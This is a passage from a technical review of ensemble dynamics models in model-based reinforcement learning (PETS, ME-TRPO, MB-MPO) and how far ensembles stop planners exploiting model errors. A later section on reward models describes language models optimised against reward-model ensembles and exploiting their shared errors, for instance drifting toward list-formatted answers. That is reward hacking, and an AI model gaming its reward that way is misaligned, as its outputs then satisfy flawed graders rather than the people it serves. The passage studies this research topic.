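Here $\mathrm{softplus}(x)=\ln(1+e^x)$, which is close to $x$ for large positive $x$ and close to zero for large negative $x$. With an upper limit of 0, a log variance of $-5$ becomes $-5.007$, while a log variance of 20 becomes almost exactly 0. The limits are trainable, and a small penalty keeps them from drifting outwards.

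The limits prevent absurd values, but they don't make the variance rise where the network has no training data. *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (2019) shows this on a noisy one-dimensional curve. The network's mean fitted the curve almost perfectly within the data and poorly outside it, but the variance was much too small and did not grow outside the data. Recalibration can improve the variance within the data. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) finds that many existing methods perform well if they are trained until the mean converges and the variance is then rescaled on a held-out dataset. According to Pineda and colleagues, PETS holds out no data. This leaves only disagreement among the ensemble members to flag unfamiliar states.

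PETS trains each member on its own bootstrap resample to encourage disagreement. From a dataset of $N$ transitions, the program draws $N$ at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a given transition appears at least once is $1-(1-1/N)^N$, or about 63% for large $N$. With five members, about 10% of the transitions appear in all five resamples and fewer than 1% appear in none. A transition in a sparsely visited region is likely to influence some members and not others, which makes their predictions differ more there.

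The drawback of resampling is that each member learns from less data. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced the combination of ensembles and probabilistic networks that PETS adopts, but trained every network on the full dataset. Random initial weights and data order gave enough variety, and resampling made the results worse. These results come from ordinary prediction problems, so they don't settle whether to resample for planning, where variety may be worth some loss of accuracy.

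### Simulating one plan

To score a candidate sequence of actions, PETS makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles. It assigns each particle to an ensemble member. The member predicts a mean and a variance for the next state, and the program draws the particle's next state from that normal distribution. It repeats this to the end of the horizon, applying the same actions to every particle, and scores the candidate by the average total reward:

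$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+T}r(s^p_\tau,a_\tau),\qquad P=20$$

With 500 candidates, 20 particles per candidate, five rounds and a 30-step horizon, choosing one action takes 1.5 million predictions. A simulation can be paused during this computation, but a robot's surroundings keep changing, and Chua and colleagues note that a controller should usually decide within 50 milliseconds.

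All 20 particles receive the same planned torques, however far apart they drift, so a PETS plan has to suit all of them at once. In the imagined rollouts of ME-TRPO and MB-MPO, by contrast, the policy chooses each action based on the current imagined state. The PETS agent will replan at the next real step, but a plan's score doesn't account for this.

Trajectory sampling has two versions. In TS1, each particle draws a new member at every step, like the per-step sampling in ME-TRPO. In TS∞, each particle keeps the same member for the whole horizon, like the per-rollout sampling in MB-MPO. With five members and 20 particles, an even assignment gives each member four particles.

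Suppose a body moves forward 1 unit per step, and the five members predict 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with no predicted variance. After 30 steps of TS∞, the particles are at 24, 27, 30, 33 and 36, with a standard deviation of 4.2. Under TS1, each particle gets a mixture of high and low predictions, so the errors partly cancel and the standard deviation is only about 0.8. The average position is 30 in both cases.

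Chua and colleagues argue that TS∞ keeps the same member throughout a rollout because the true dynamics are a fixed function and each member is one guess at it. TS1 redraws the member, which they say prevents the particles from separating merely because one member's error compounds over many steps. Their code uses TS∞ by default, whereas *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes TS1 as the typical way to run such an ensemble.

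The paper also tests three simpler ways to simulate a plan:

- Expectation propagates a single state, using the average prediction at each step and ignoring all uncertainty.
- Moment matching pools the predictions for all particles and members, fits one normal distribution to them, and redraws every particle from it.
- Distribution sampling does the fitting separately for each particle, across the members only, so the particles as a group can still form several clusters.

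Averages can be misleading when the possible outcomes fall into clusters. If half the members predict that a balanced pole falls left and half that it falls right, the average prediction is an upright pole, which no member predicted. A normal distribution fitted to these predictions has the right mean and spread, but is still centred on the upright position. Trajectory sampling keeps the two clusters apart. In the experiments, though, the type of model mattered more than how its predictions were propagated.

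### Splitting the spread into noise and ignorance

The particles spread for two reasons, because each member predicts a variance and because the members' means differ. The law of total variance separates the two. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, apply it to Bayesian networks, and for an ensemble with $K$ members it becomes

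$$\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k\sigma_k^2+\frac1K\sum_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{total variance}}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are member $k$'s mean and variance, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The first sum is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. Suppose the members make these predictions of a runner's velocity at the next step:

| Member | Mean | Variance | Squared distance from average mean |
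|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Average | 2.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The total variance is 0.15, of which two-thirds (0.10) is epistemic. More data from similar states should bring the members' means closer together and shrink the epistemic part, but the other 0.05 would remain if it represents randomness in the environment. Most of the disagreement comes from member 5, which predicts an unusually high velocity. The formula doesn't show whether member 5 is wrong or the only one that is right.

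TS∞ allows the same split over a whole plan, because each particle stays with one member throughout. The variance among particles of the same member is aleatoric, and the variance of the members' average positions is epistemic. With only four particles per member, this estimate is rough. If all five members were identical and predicted a variance of 0.05, chance differences between the groups of particles would still give an apparent epistemic variance of about 0.01 after a single step.

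Under TS1, particles have no fixed member, so they cannot be grouped this way. In *Mind the Uncertainty*, Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by also propagating the members' average predictions and measuring disagreement along that second path. PETS does not use the split to choose actions.

### How disagreement changes a plan

When the members agree, the particles stay together and the score depends on the planned actions all the way to the horizon. When they disagree, the particles separate, and Chua and colleagues argue that rewards late in the plan then depend less on the choice of action, so the planner effectively ignores what it cannot predict. A deterministic model simulated as a single path lacks this mechanism, so distant rewards keep their full influence even as the model's errors compound.

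Suppose the reward at distance $d$ from a target is $e^{-d^2/2}$. If the model predicts a single position, a plan that ends on the target earns 1 and a plan that ends one unit away earns 0.61, a difference of 0.39. If the particles instead spread around those two positions with a standard deviation of 3, the average rewards are 0.316 and 0.301, a difference of 0.015. The choice between the plans then depends almost entirely on earlier, more predictable steps.

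This effect depends on the reward. If the reward is forward velocity, the average reward depends only on the particles' mean velocity, so their spread alone doesn't change it. In a runner, disagreement can still leave the particles in different postures, so that the same torque helps some and hinders others, which weakens the influence of late actions.

Chua and colleagues tested the argument by varying the horizon on half-cheetah, with five repeats. Deterministic propagation performed poorly when the horizon was too long, while the probabilistic methods were robust to long horizons. This fits their explanation, but the test measured reward, not how strongly the late actions affected the score.

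### A planner that maximises the average

PETS maximises the mean reward over the particles and does not directly penalise or reward their spread. A plan that earns 10 on every particle scores the same as one that earns 0 on half of them and 20 on the rest. Under TS∞, PETS can therefore choose a plan whose high average comes from one member's error, as MB-MPO can with policies. Only the shape of the reward can make the planner cautious. For example, if the reward is $-d^2$, where $d$ is the distance to a target, the average falls as the particles spread around the target.

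Sampling can also miss rare failures. If a plan causes a fall 5% of the time, none of its 20 particles will include the fall in 36% of evaluations. Because CEM compares hundreds of candidates, it tends to favour risky plans whose particles happened to avoid the fall.

Vlastelica and colleagues built a maze to show the consequences. A cube has to cross lava by one of three bridges, and random gusts can push it off the shortest one. They gave two planners the same trained ensemble. The one that optimised average cost, as PETS does, sometimes tried the windy bridge and reached the goal in 58% of 50 runs. Adding a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty raised this to as much as 96%, though a very large penalty made the cube move very slowly. The ensemble had modelled the wind well enough for a planner to avoid it, but the planner that averaged cost made too little use of that information. The test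 concerned noise in the environment, not errors in the model, so it is only indirect evidence about exploitation.

PETS also does not seek out disagreement in order to learn from it. Chua and colleagues say that epistemic uncertainty would be especially useful for directing exploration, but leave this to future work. They warn that an algorithm that cannot separate epistemic uncertainty from noise might keep visiting noisy states, even though more data would not make those states more predictable. Depeweg and colleagues tested the distinction with Bayesian neural networks on three small prediction problems. Choosing new data by epistemic rather than total uncertainty gave clearly better predictions on two of the problems and about equally good predictions on the third.

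In PETS, exploration is a by-product of the search. The agent visits an unfamiliar state if the models predict a high average reward there, and the visit supplies data to correct the models. If they wrongly predict a low reward, the agent may never go there. In the maze, the PETS planner found a route over one of the longer bridges and then stopped exploring. When Vlastelica and colleagues added a bonus for epistemic uncertainty, the cube explored much more of the maze.

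## Theory: how far averaging over models can limit exploitation

ME-TRPO, MB-MPO and PETS all search for the policy or plan with the highest average return across the ensemble. An average of several predictions is usually more accurate than a single one, but the optimiser still picks the highest predicted return, which can be high because the models overestimate it. How much averaging reduces this error depends mostly on how similar the members' errors are.

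### Why the winning plan disappoints

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed the effect behind the earlier example of 1,000 equally good policies, where the estimate for the apparent winner was too high by about 3.24. The overestimate would be 2.04 with 30 options and 0.85 with three.

Their Bayesian remedy is to move each estimate towards what seemed likely beforehand, moving less reliable estimates further. If all the estimates are equally unreliable and the options seemed equally promising, this lowers the expected value of the winner but doesn't change which option wins. To change the choice, the decision maker has to know which estimates are less reliable, and disagreement among ensemble members may indicate which ones those are.

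The same effect appears when a policy trains on several simulators at once. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call it the simulation optimization bias. They draw $n$ physics simulators at random, with different masses and friction coefficients, and write $J_i(\theta)$ for the return of policy $\theta$ in simulator $i$. Then

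$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i(\theta)\Big]\ \ge\ \max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\theta)\big]$$

The left side is an optimised policy's apparent return on the simulators it trained on. The right side is the best return any policy could achieve over all the simulators that might have been drawn.

They also prove that the left side never increases with $n$. An average over $n+1$ simulators equals the average of $n+1$ smaller averages, each of which leaves out one simulator. A policy tuned to one of these smaller averages does at least as well on it as a policy tuned to all of them together. The smaller set therefore allows at least as much optimism.

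Adding simulators therefore lowers the apparent return towards the right side of the inequality, but that side describes an average over simulators, not the real robot. If the simulators are learned networks, any error that remains in the average of infinitely many networks will remain however large the ensemble is.

### Errors that the members share

Take 1,000 equally good plans and $K$ ensemble members, each with errors of standard deviation 1, and let $r$ be the correlation between two members' errors. At $r=0$ the members err independently, and at $r=1$ they all make the same mistakes. The average of their errors has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{r+(1-r)/K}$, so the average estimate for the winning plan is too high by

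$$3.24\,\sqrt{r+\frac{1-r}{K}}$$

| Members | $r=0$ | $r=0.2$ | $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 1.94 | 2.51 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 1.59 | 2.35 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.45 | 2.29 |

When the members' errors are independent, averaging five members cuts the excess by more than half. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five removes less than a quarter of the excess, and adding fifteen more removes only another 0.16. Even at a correlation of 0.2, an unlimited number of members does no better than five independent ones. Averaging cancels only the errors that differ between members, and the optimiser can exploit the errors they share just as it would in a single model.

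Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study the same problem for models that grade a language model's answers. They use the formula to define an effective number of members, $K/(1+(K-1)r)$. At $r=0.5$, an ensemble of 20 is equivalent to 1.9 independent members, and adding more members cannot raise that number above two.

If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, picking the best of $N$ plans gives an expected excess of at most $\sqrt{2v\ln N}$, where $v$ is the variance of the average error. This bound grows so slowly with $N$ that a small reduction in $v$ can offset a much larger search. With five independent members, a planner would have to search trillions of plans before the excess returned to 3.24, but about 40,000 would be enough if the members' errors had a correlation of 0.5.

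### What the example leaves out

In the example, the excess does no harm because the plans are equally good. If the plans differ in quality, the excess is smaller. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaces some faulty simulation results in their original paper, gives figures for three equally spaced options. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the excess falls from 0.85 to 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the excess is only 0.07. The excess is therefore largest when many plans are nearly equally good, as slight variations on a running gait probably are.

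The example also treats the 1,000 errors as unrelated, but similar plans usually have similar errors. This similarity reduces the number of independent chances to find a large error, but it also makes large errors easier to find, because an optimiser that starts near one can move towards it step by step. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches that react to earlier results, provided that the errors remain unbiased and no more variable given everything the search has found so far. Policy training can easily break this condition by moving the policy into states without data, where the errors are larger.

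A return is the sum of many rewards, so consistent errors accumulate. If a model overrates the reward at each of 200 steps by 0.1, the predicted return is too high by 20. If the errors have the same size but random signs, their sum has a standard deviation of only about 1.4. Consistent errors are therefore much more dangerous than erratic ones, even without counting how an error at one step changes the states at later steps.

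The example also leaves out fresh data, which matters more than the other omissions. It treats the models' errors as constant, but in the 2018 methods each round of real experience can correct them. Even errors shared by all members can be corrected, since a recorded transition can contradict every member at once. At best, then, the formula describes how much exploitation can happen within one round.

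### Four ways in which an ensemble could help

Kurutach and colleagues describe their ensemble as a form of regularisation, in which the policy has to perform well over many possible futures. This description covers several mechanisms that could work independently.

The formula above works by averaging, which requires neither switching between models nor measuring their disagreement. The gains from averaging should level off after a few members.

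Switching members during a rollout, as in the half-cheetah example, works best against errors that a policy can exploit only when the same member makes the predictions for several steps in a row. With five members, averaging over whole rollouts would still leave a fifth of the gain from such an error. Switching is no better than averaging against an error that the policy can exploit in a single step, and it doesn't help against an error that all the members share.

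ME-TRPO's vote stops training early, which limits how long the optimiser can search for errors. In principle, one could train a policy in a single model and use the others only for this vote. Muratore and colleagues have a stricter stopping rule. They estimate how much better some other policy could do than the current one on the same sample of simulators, and end training when the difference is small. Policies trained this way worked on a physical ball-balancing plate and a physical cart-pole without further training. But Muratore and colleagues can create a new simulator by drawing new masses and friction coefficients, whereas a new ensemble member has to learn from the same recorded data as the old ones.

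Disagreement could also flag the states where the models are doubtful, so that the algorithm can avoid them or collect data there. Afrin and Shihab show a limit to this. If each member's errors have variance 1, the expected disagreement (measured as the variance of the members' predictions) is

$$\frac{K-1}{K}(1-r)$$

If five members each have an error variance of 1 and their errors are independent, the disagreement is 0.8 and the error variance left after averaging is 0.2. With a correlation of 0.5, the disagreement falls to 0.4 and the remaining error variance rises to 0.6. The two always add up to 1 as long as each member's error variance stays at 1, so lower disagreement then goes with more remaining error. Disagreement works as a warning only if errors grow in unfamiliar states and do so differently in different members. Whether this happens in dynamics models has to be measured.

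No statistic computed from the ensemble members' predictions alone can reveal an error they all share. Suppose five members all predict a return of 100. The prediction may be right, or the true return may be 60 and every member may overestimate it by 40. The predictions are identical in both cases, so distinguishing them requires outside evidence, such as a trial in the real environment.

### The average or the worst member

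An alternative to averaging is to score each plan by the ensemble member that gives it the lowest return. To compare the two rules, suppose that 990 plans stay in familiar states, where each member's error has a standard deviation of 0.2. Another ten plans lead into unfamiliar states, where the standard deviation is 2, and these ten are truly worse by 1. The table gives the approximate chance that the planner picks one of the ten bad plans:

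| Scoring rule | $r=0$ | $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 90% | 90% |
| Average of five | 54% | 84% |
| Worst of five | 2% | 31% |

Averaging shrinks the errors in familiar and unfamiliar states by the same factor, so plans that pass through unfamiliar states still have by far the largest errors and are often selected. The worst-member rule, which scores each plan by its lowest predicted return across the ensemble, gives a low score to any plan on which the members' predictions differ widely. It therefore acts much like subtracting a penalty for disagreement, as later methods for fixed datasets do explicitly.

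The rule fails when every member overrates the same plan. With five members, this happens for one plan in 32 if their errors are independent and for one in six if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Pessimism can also lead to rejecting good plans. If the ten unfamiliar plans were better by 1 instead of worse, averaging over five independent members would almost always choose one of them, while the worst-member rule would choose none of them about a quarter of the time. The slow progress of the pessimistic version on the FERMI laser is consistent with this.

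A stronger form of pessimism lets an opponent pick a new member at every step. This idea comes from robust Markov decision processes, in which the agent maximises its return against the worst transition probabilities in a permitted set. Foffano (2022), in *REAL Reinforcement Learning*, uses an ensemble of three dynamics models as the permitted set and trains a second network to act as the opponent. The objective is

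$$\max_\pi\ \min_\xi\ v_{\pi,\xi}(s)$$

where $\xi$ is the opponent's rule for choosing members and $v_{\pi,\xi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$. The opponent can string together bad predictions from different members into a sequence that no single member would produce, so this is more pessimistic than using the worst member for a whole rollout.

On a cart-pole balancing task, the method did far better than training on the average of the three predictions. On a pendulum and a small grid world, it mainly learned faster at first. Foffano attributes the improvement to the opponent alone, but on cart-pole, versions in which the opponent chose at random up to 90% of the time ended with roughly the same return. Much of the lasting advantage may therefore have come from switching between members instead of averaging their predictions, and pessimism may have helped mostly at the start.

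### Shared errors in reward models

Researchers have measured the effect of shared errors most directly in language models. A reward model is a network trained on people's preferences to score a language model's answers, and a language model optimised against it can exploit its errors. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models from the same pretrained network and treated a larger model's scores as correct. They mislabelled a quarter of the training preferences, then used the ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. As the number of answers grew, picking by the average score eventually gave worse answers, but picking by the lowest score, or by the average minus a penalty on the variance, did not. Ensembles of four and five members usually performed similarly.

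Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. Using real human preferences, they found that taking the lowest score worked less well than other ways of combining the members' scores. In a summarisation task, summaries picked by a single reward model beat the original model's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with five reward models fine-tuned with different random seeds, and to 90% with five that had also been pretrained separately. But some errors survived even in the separately pretrained ensembles. About 8% of the answers in the preference data for a helpful assistant were lists, but after optimisation against the ensemble roughly half were, because the members all overrated lists. The two papers may have reached different conclusions about the lowest score because Coste and colleagues' random mislabelling greatly increased disagreement among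 the members, which gives a pessimistic rule more disagreement to penalise.

In more recent work, Afrin and Shihab estimate that four reward models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. This probably overstates the overlap somewhat, because they measured errors against another learned model, whose own errors look like errors shared by all four. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used language models from different laboratories to grade answers to factual questions. When one grader rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. The two models trained with a majority vote of five graders as the reward stopped answering 85% and 95% of the questions about capitals of former states that they had previously answered correctly. This is shared error but not exploitation,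 because the graders underrated good answers. The members of a dynamics ensemble share even more of their design and training data, but they also receive new data from the real environment, unlike the graders and reward models in these experiments.

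## What the 2018 papers' own experiments isolate

In theory, an ensemble limits exploitation only to the extent that its members make different errors. The 2018 papers mostly measured how much reward their complete methods earned in MuJoCo and how much real data they needed. Each method combined an ensemble with several other changes, so a good overall result doesn't show what the ensemble contributed. The ablations are more informative, although many changed more than one thing at once.

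### How much real data the methods saved

All three papers compare their method with model-free algorithms, which learn directly from real experience. Kurutach and colleagues report that ME-TRPO matched these algorithms with roughly 100 times less data on six tasks, from Swimmer to Humanoid. Clavera and colleagues, also using six tasks, report that MB-MPO needed 10 to 100 times less data. It needed 20 to 50 times less on the swimmer and a simulated robot arm, and about 100 times less on the ant, the hopper and the walker. The easier tasks took about 30 minutes of real experience and the harder ones 90 minutes.

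Chua and colleagues tested PETS on cart-pole, on reaching and pushing with a simulated arm, and on half-cheetah. In the published paper, they report that PETS needed 125 times less data on half-cheetah than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and 8 times less than Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), both model-free algorithms. In earlier versions, including the workshop version, they reported 25 times less data than SAC.

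Such ratios depend on the performance level the method has to match, and an algorithm that levels off low is easy to match. PETS reached PPO's final level on all four tasks within 100 trials. But a conference reviewer of Chua and colleagues' paper pointed out that PETS did not outperform SAC on half-cheetah, and that the model-free algorithms ended at very different levels on that task.

The ratios also depend on how efficiently the model-free algorithm uses its data. In the ME-TRPO comparison, ordinary TRPO used 50,000 real steps for every policy update, as many as ME-TRPO collects in nearly 17 rounds. Large batches make each update more reliable but don't save data, so ME-TRPO's advantage would probably have been smaller against a version of TRPO tuned to use less data.

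The methods needed less data but more computation. On half-cheetah, MB-MPO used 70 times less data than TRPO but took 7 hours to reach its best performance, compared with 5.5 hours for TRPO. ME-TRPO took about four and a half days on Ant, most of it spent training the ensemble.

The test conditions were favourable in some ways. The algorithms received the reward function, and runs lasted only 100 or 200 steps in the ME-TRPO experiments and 200 in most of the MB-MPO ones, compared with 1,000 in the standard versions of the running tasks. Shorter runs give model errors less time to accumulate. Kurutach and colleagues also altered Hopper so that a penalty in the reward replaced a rule that ends the run early. *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2019) notes that researchers at the time often experimented with environments of their own design.

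Some results also varied between runs. The notes with the *ME-TRPO* code describe results on Swimmer, Snake, Half Cheetah and Hopper as reliable, and those on Ant and Humanoid as less reliable. The MB-MPO results are averages over at least three random seeds, few enough that one unlucky run could change the average a lot.

Chua and colleagues averaged over ten repeats, but their learning curves show the highest reward each run had reached so far, so the curves can never fall. If an agent has stopped improving and its reward varies around 5,000 with a standard deviation of 500, its curve will still reach about 6,250 after 100 trials. Such curves are particularly unhelpful for studying exploitation, because a plan that exploits the model shows up as a sudden bad trial in the real environment, which the curves hide.

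### ME-TRPO: the optimiser, the ensemble and the vote

ME-TRPO changed the basic model-based loop in three ways. It replaced backpropagation through time with TRPO, used an ensemble instead of a single model for imagined rollouts, and used a vote among the ensemble's members to decide when to stop policy training. Kurutach and colleagues introduced the changes in stages.

"Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization" first compares policy optimisers using a single dynamics model. Policy-gradient methods, which use the model only as a simulator, were more stable than backpropagation through the model and produced much better policies, with TRPO performing best. A substantial part of ME-TRPO's advantage over the basic loop therefore comes from the policy optimiser rather than the ensemble.

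The same caution applies to the comparison with Stochastic Value Gradients (SVG), an older model-based method. SVG did not perform as well as the model-free algorithms, but it differs from ME-TRPO both in using one model and in differentiating through it. Kurutach and colleagues report no run that combines an ensemble with backpropagation, so it is unclear whether the ensemble would have helped without TRPO.

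Next they kept TRPO and varied the ensemble size, testing 1, 5, 10 and 20 models. Performance kept improving as the ensemble grew, most noticeably on Half Cheetah and Ant, where the dynamics are harder to learn. This is the paper's best evidence for the ensemble, because the optimiser stayed the same.

However, the number of members that generate the rollouts and the number that vote changed together, and a larger ensemble makes the vote stricter. The earlier coin-toss calculation, for updates that make no real difference, gives these chances of passing a check at the 70% threshold:

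| Members | Improvements needed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 19% |
| 10 | 7 | 17% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% |

Large ensembles tend to end a round sooner once real progress has stopped. Some of the improvement attributed to more varied rollouts may come from this earlier stopping.

The continued improvement up to 20 members is also hard to explain by averaging alone, unless the members' errors are fairly independent. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good plans, going from five members to 20 halves the overestimate if the errors are independent, but reduces it by only 6% if their correlation is 0.5. The experiment cannot show whether the improvement came from averaging independent errors or from a stricter vote.

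In an appendix, Kurutach and colleagues separate the two roles by starting from five members and changing one component at a time. One set of runs changed how the members generate rollouts, and drawing a new member at every step was the most robust choice. Another set changed only the stopping rule, comparing the vote with stopping after a fixed number of updates (5 or 50) and with checking the average return of the training rollouts, a single member, or the policy's real performance in MuJoCo.

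The vote worked well across the tasks. A fixed number of updates also worked well when the number was right, so the vote mainly saves the user from finding that number. The vote has a threshold, a checking interval and a limit on how long failure can continue, although Kurutach and colleagues say that it adds no extra settings to tune.

Surprisingly, checking real performance was not the best rule, even though it should detect exploitation as soon as it does any harm. Kurutach and colleagues explain that this rule is too cautious and allows too little exploration, which leaves the dynamics models poorly trained. A policy optimized slightly too far against the models collects the data that would correct them.

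This finding makes the other ablations harder to interpret. If some exploitation during one round leads to better models in the next, a method that prevents more exploitation won't necessarily earn a higher final return. The size experiment measured returns, so it shows that larger ensembles led to better policies, but not that they reduced exploitation. The paper's one direct measurement of exploitation, the Swimmer comparison of predicted and real returns, covers only a single model. The same comparison for a five-model ensemble would have been a much better test of whether ensembles reduce exploitation.

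### PETS: variance or several members

PETS changed the dynamics model in two ways, by having each network predict a variance and by using five networks. Chua and colleagues tested all four combinations. They also varied how the predictions were propagated through a plan, which gave 14 variants on each of four tasks. Their overall ranking was:

| | One network | Five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next state only | Fourth | Third |
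| Predicts a mean and a variance | Second | Best |

A single network that predicted a variance therefore ranked above an ensemble of networks that did not. The variance output seems to have mattered at least as much as having several members, which is some evidence against the view that disagreement among members was the main protection. But a ranking doesn't show how large the differences were, and Chua and colleagues describe both middle options as close to the best. Cart-pole was an exception, since the full combination did not come first there.

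The conference reviewers of the paper by Chua and colleagues drew different conclusions from these results. One wrote that most of the gain came from the probabilistic output, and that ensembling clearly helped on only one of the four tasks. Another concluded that both components significantly improved performance. The ranking fits the first reading better, but both components may well have helped on the harder tasks.

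It may seem odd that predicting a variance helps in tasks with almost no randomness. One possible reason is that it changes how the network learns. With an ordinary squared-error loss, a prediction error of $e$ pulls on the predicted mean with a strength of $2e$. With the PETS loss, the strength is

$$\frac{2e}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the predicted variance. Suppose that a network is typically wrong by 0.1, but by 1 when a foot strikes the ground. Under the squared-error loss, a foot strike pulls ten times as hard as an ordinary transition. If the network has learned to predict variances that match its squared errors, 0.01 and 1, the ordinary transition pulls ten times as hard as the foot strike. The network then fits the predictable transitions more closely and is less distracted by the jolts it can't predict.

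If this explanation is right, part of the gain came from a more accurate model rather than from a planner that took uncertainty into account. This fits Chua and colleagues' finding that using uncertainty during learning had a significant effect, while more advanced ways of propagating it through a plan brought only minor improvements. If the spread of the particles had been the main protection, how uncertainty was propagated should have mattered more.

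The variance output has a clearer purpose when the environment is noisy. In a separate test, Chua and colleagues added random noise to the robot's actions, with a standard deviation of up to 20% of the permitted range. Probabilistic ensembles performed better and more consistently than deterministic models. This result supports modelling the noise, but it is little evidence about exploitation, which is a problem even without noise.

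Five networks might also beat one simply because they have five times as many weights and their average prediction is usually more accurate than a single member's. An ensemble could earn more reward for these reasons even if the planner never exploited model errors. None of the three papers reports a comparison with a single network as large as the whole ensemble. Model capacity does matter for PETS, since a linear model could not capture the half-cheetah's dynamics well enough to control it.

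Replacing random shooting with CEM brought a further gain on half-cheetah. This comparison used the MuJoCo simulator itself as the model, so the ensemble can't explain any of the gain. The comparison doesn't show how much CEM helps when the model is wrong. A stronger search finds better plans but also more of the model's errors, so the gain could be smaller with a learned model, especially a single deterministic one.

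Chua and colleagues say they used CEM in all their other experiments, so the choice of search method doesn't distort the ranking of the four model types. PETS builds on an earlier planner that used random shooting, so the search method does matter for comparisons with that planner's original results.

### MB-MPO: an ensemble is present on both sides

Clavera and colleagues compared MB-MPO with ME-TRPO and with a planner that uses a learned model. The planner failed completely on the hopper, which requires planning further ahead. ME-TRPO learned better policies than the planner, but it learned more slowly than MB-MPO, and its final policies were worse than MB-MPO's on the complex tasks. Both ME-TRPO and MB-MPO use an ensemble, so the difference must come from something else. Possible causes are that MB-MPO adds adaptation, trains its members on different subsets of the data, uses a single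 member throughout each rollout and does not have its members vote.

Clavera and colleagues also varied the ensemble size on half-cheetah. Larger ensembles performed better, but with diminishing gains, which is roughly what the theory predicts for members with partly shared errors. However, the ensemble again has more than one role, because each extra member also gives the policy another task to adapt to and produces another adapted policy to collect real data. With a single member, there would be no differences between models to adapt to, so removing the ensemble from MB-MPO would remove most of the method.

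Clavera and colleagues removed the adaptation by setting the inner step size $\alpha$ to zero on half-cheetah, with runs of 1,000 steps and three random seeds. With adaptation, all three runs converged steadily to the best performance. Without it, learning became unstable, and depending on the seed, the policy could learn properly, get stuck at a poor level, or lose good behaviour it had already learned.

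All of these runs used the ensemble, so it was not enough by itself to keep training stable over 1,000 steps. This is the clearest evidence in the three papers against relying on an ensemble alone, though it comes from three seeds on one task. It also doesn't show that ME-TRPO's use of an ensemble would fail, because MB-MPO without adaptation lacks the vote and doesn't switch ensemble members within a rollout.

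Setting $\alpha$ to zero also changes the real data, because the adapted policies become identical to the original one and the agent no longer collects data with five different policies. In the data-collection test described earlier, the policy trained with adaptation in both conditions, and collecting data with the adapted policies added only 11–12%. That seems too small to explain the difference between steady convergence and losing good behaviour, so most of the stability probably came from the adaptive training.

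In another experiment, Clavera and colleagues trained ME-TRPO and MB-MPO on half-cheetah with five models whose predictions they had deliberately corrupted with biased noise. In every round, they drew a separate bias $b$ for each model uniformly from between 0 and a maximum $b_{\max}$, then added noise with mean $b$ and standard deviation 0.1 to the predicted states. With $b_{\max}$ at 0.5 or 1, ME-TRPO failed to learn a policy, but MB-MPO still learned to run forwards.

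Because every bias is positive, much of the injected error is common to all five members. With $b_{\max}=1$, the average bias is 0.5, and about three-quarters of the mean squared bias comes from this common shift:

$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}[b])^2}{\mathbb{E}[b^2]}=\frac{b_{\max}^2/4}{b_{\max}^2/3}=\frac34$$

Averaging over members or switching between them cannot remove a bias that all members share, so ME-TRPO's failure is expected. MB-MPO's success is harder to explain. Clavera and colleagues attribute it to adaptation, which should help with the part of the bias that differs between members, but it is not obvious why it should help with the shared part.

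The bias also affected every state and returned in every round, however much data the agent had collected, whereas a learned model is usually accurate where data are dense and improves as data accumulate. The experiment shows that MB-MPO tolerates bad models better than ME-TRPO, but not how either method handles a few large errors in unfamiliar states, where exploitation usually happens.

Clavera and colleagues also varied how long the policy trains between rounds of data collection. More steps helped up to a point, but with 60 steps per round, the policy could settle early on a poor solution. They suggest that a policy trained too long between rounds may stop exploring before the models are accurate, because the learned randomness of its actions usually shrinks during training. This failure resembles exploitation, but their proposed remedies, fixing the amount of randomness or rewarding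 it, don't involve the ensemble.

### Dividing up the gains

Some of the gains in the three papers can be attributed to the ensemble, usually together with another change made at the same time.

| Method | Gain that can be assigned to the ensemble | Gain that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| ME-TRPO | The improvement from one member to 20 with the optimiser unchanged, largest on Half Cheetah and Ant. More varied rollouts and a stricter vote both contribute, in unknown proportions. | The improvement from replacing backpropagation with TRPO, which appears with a single model. |
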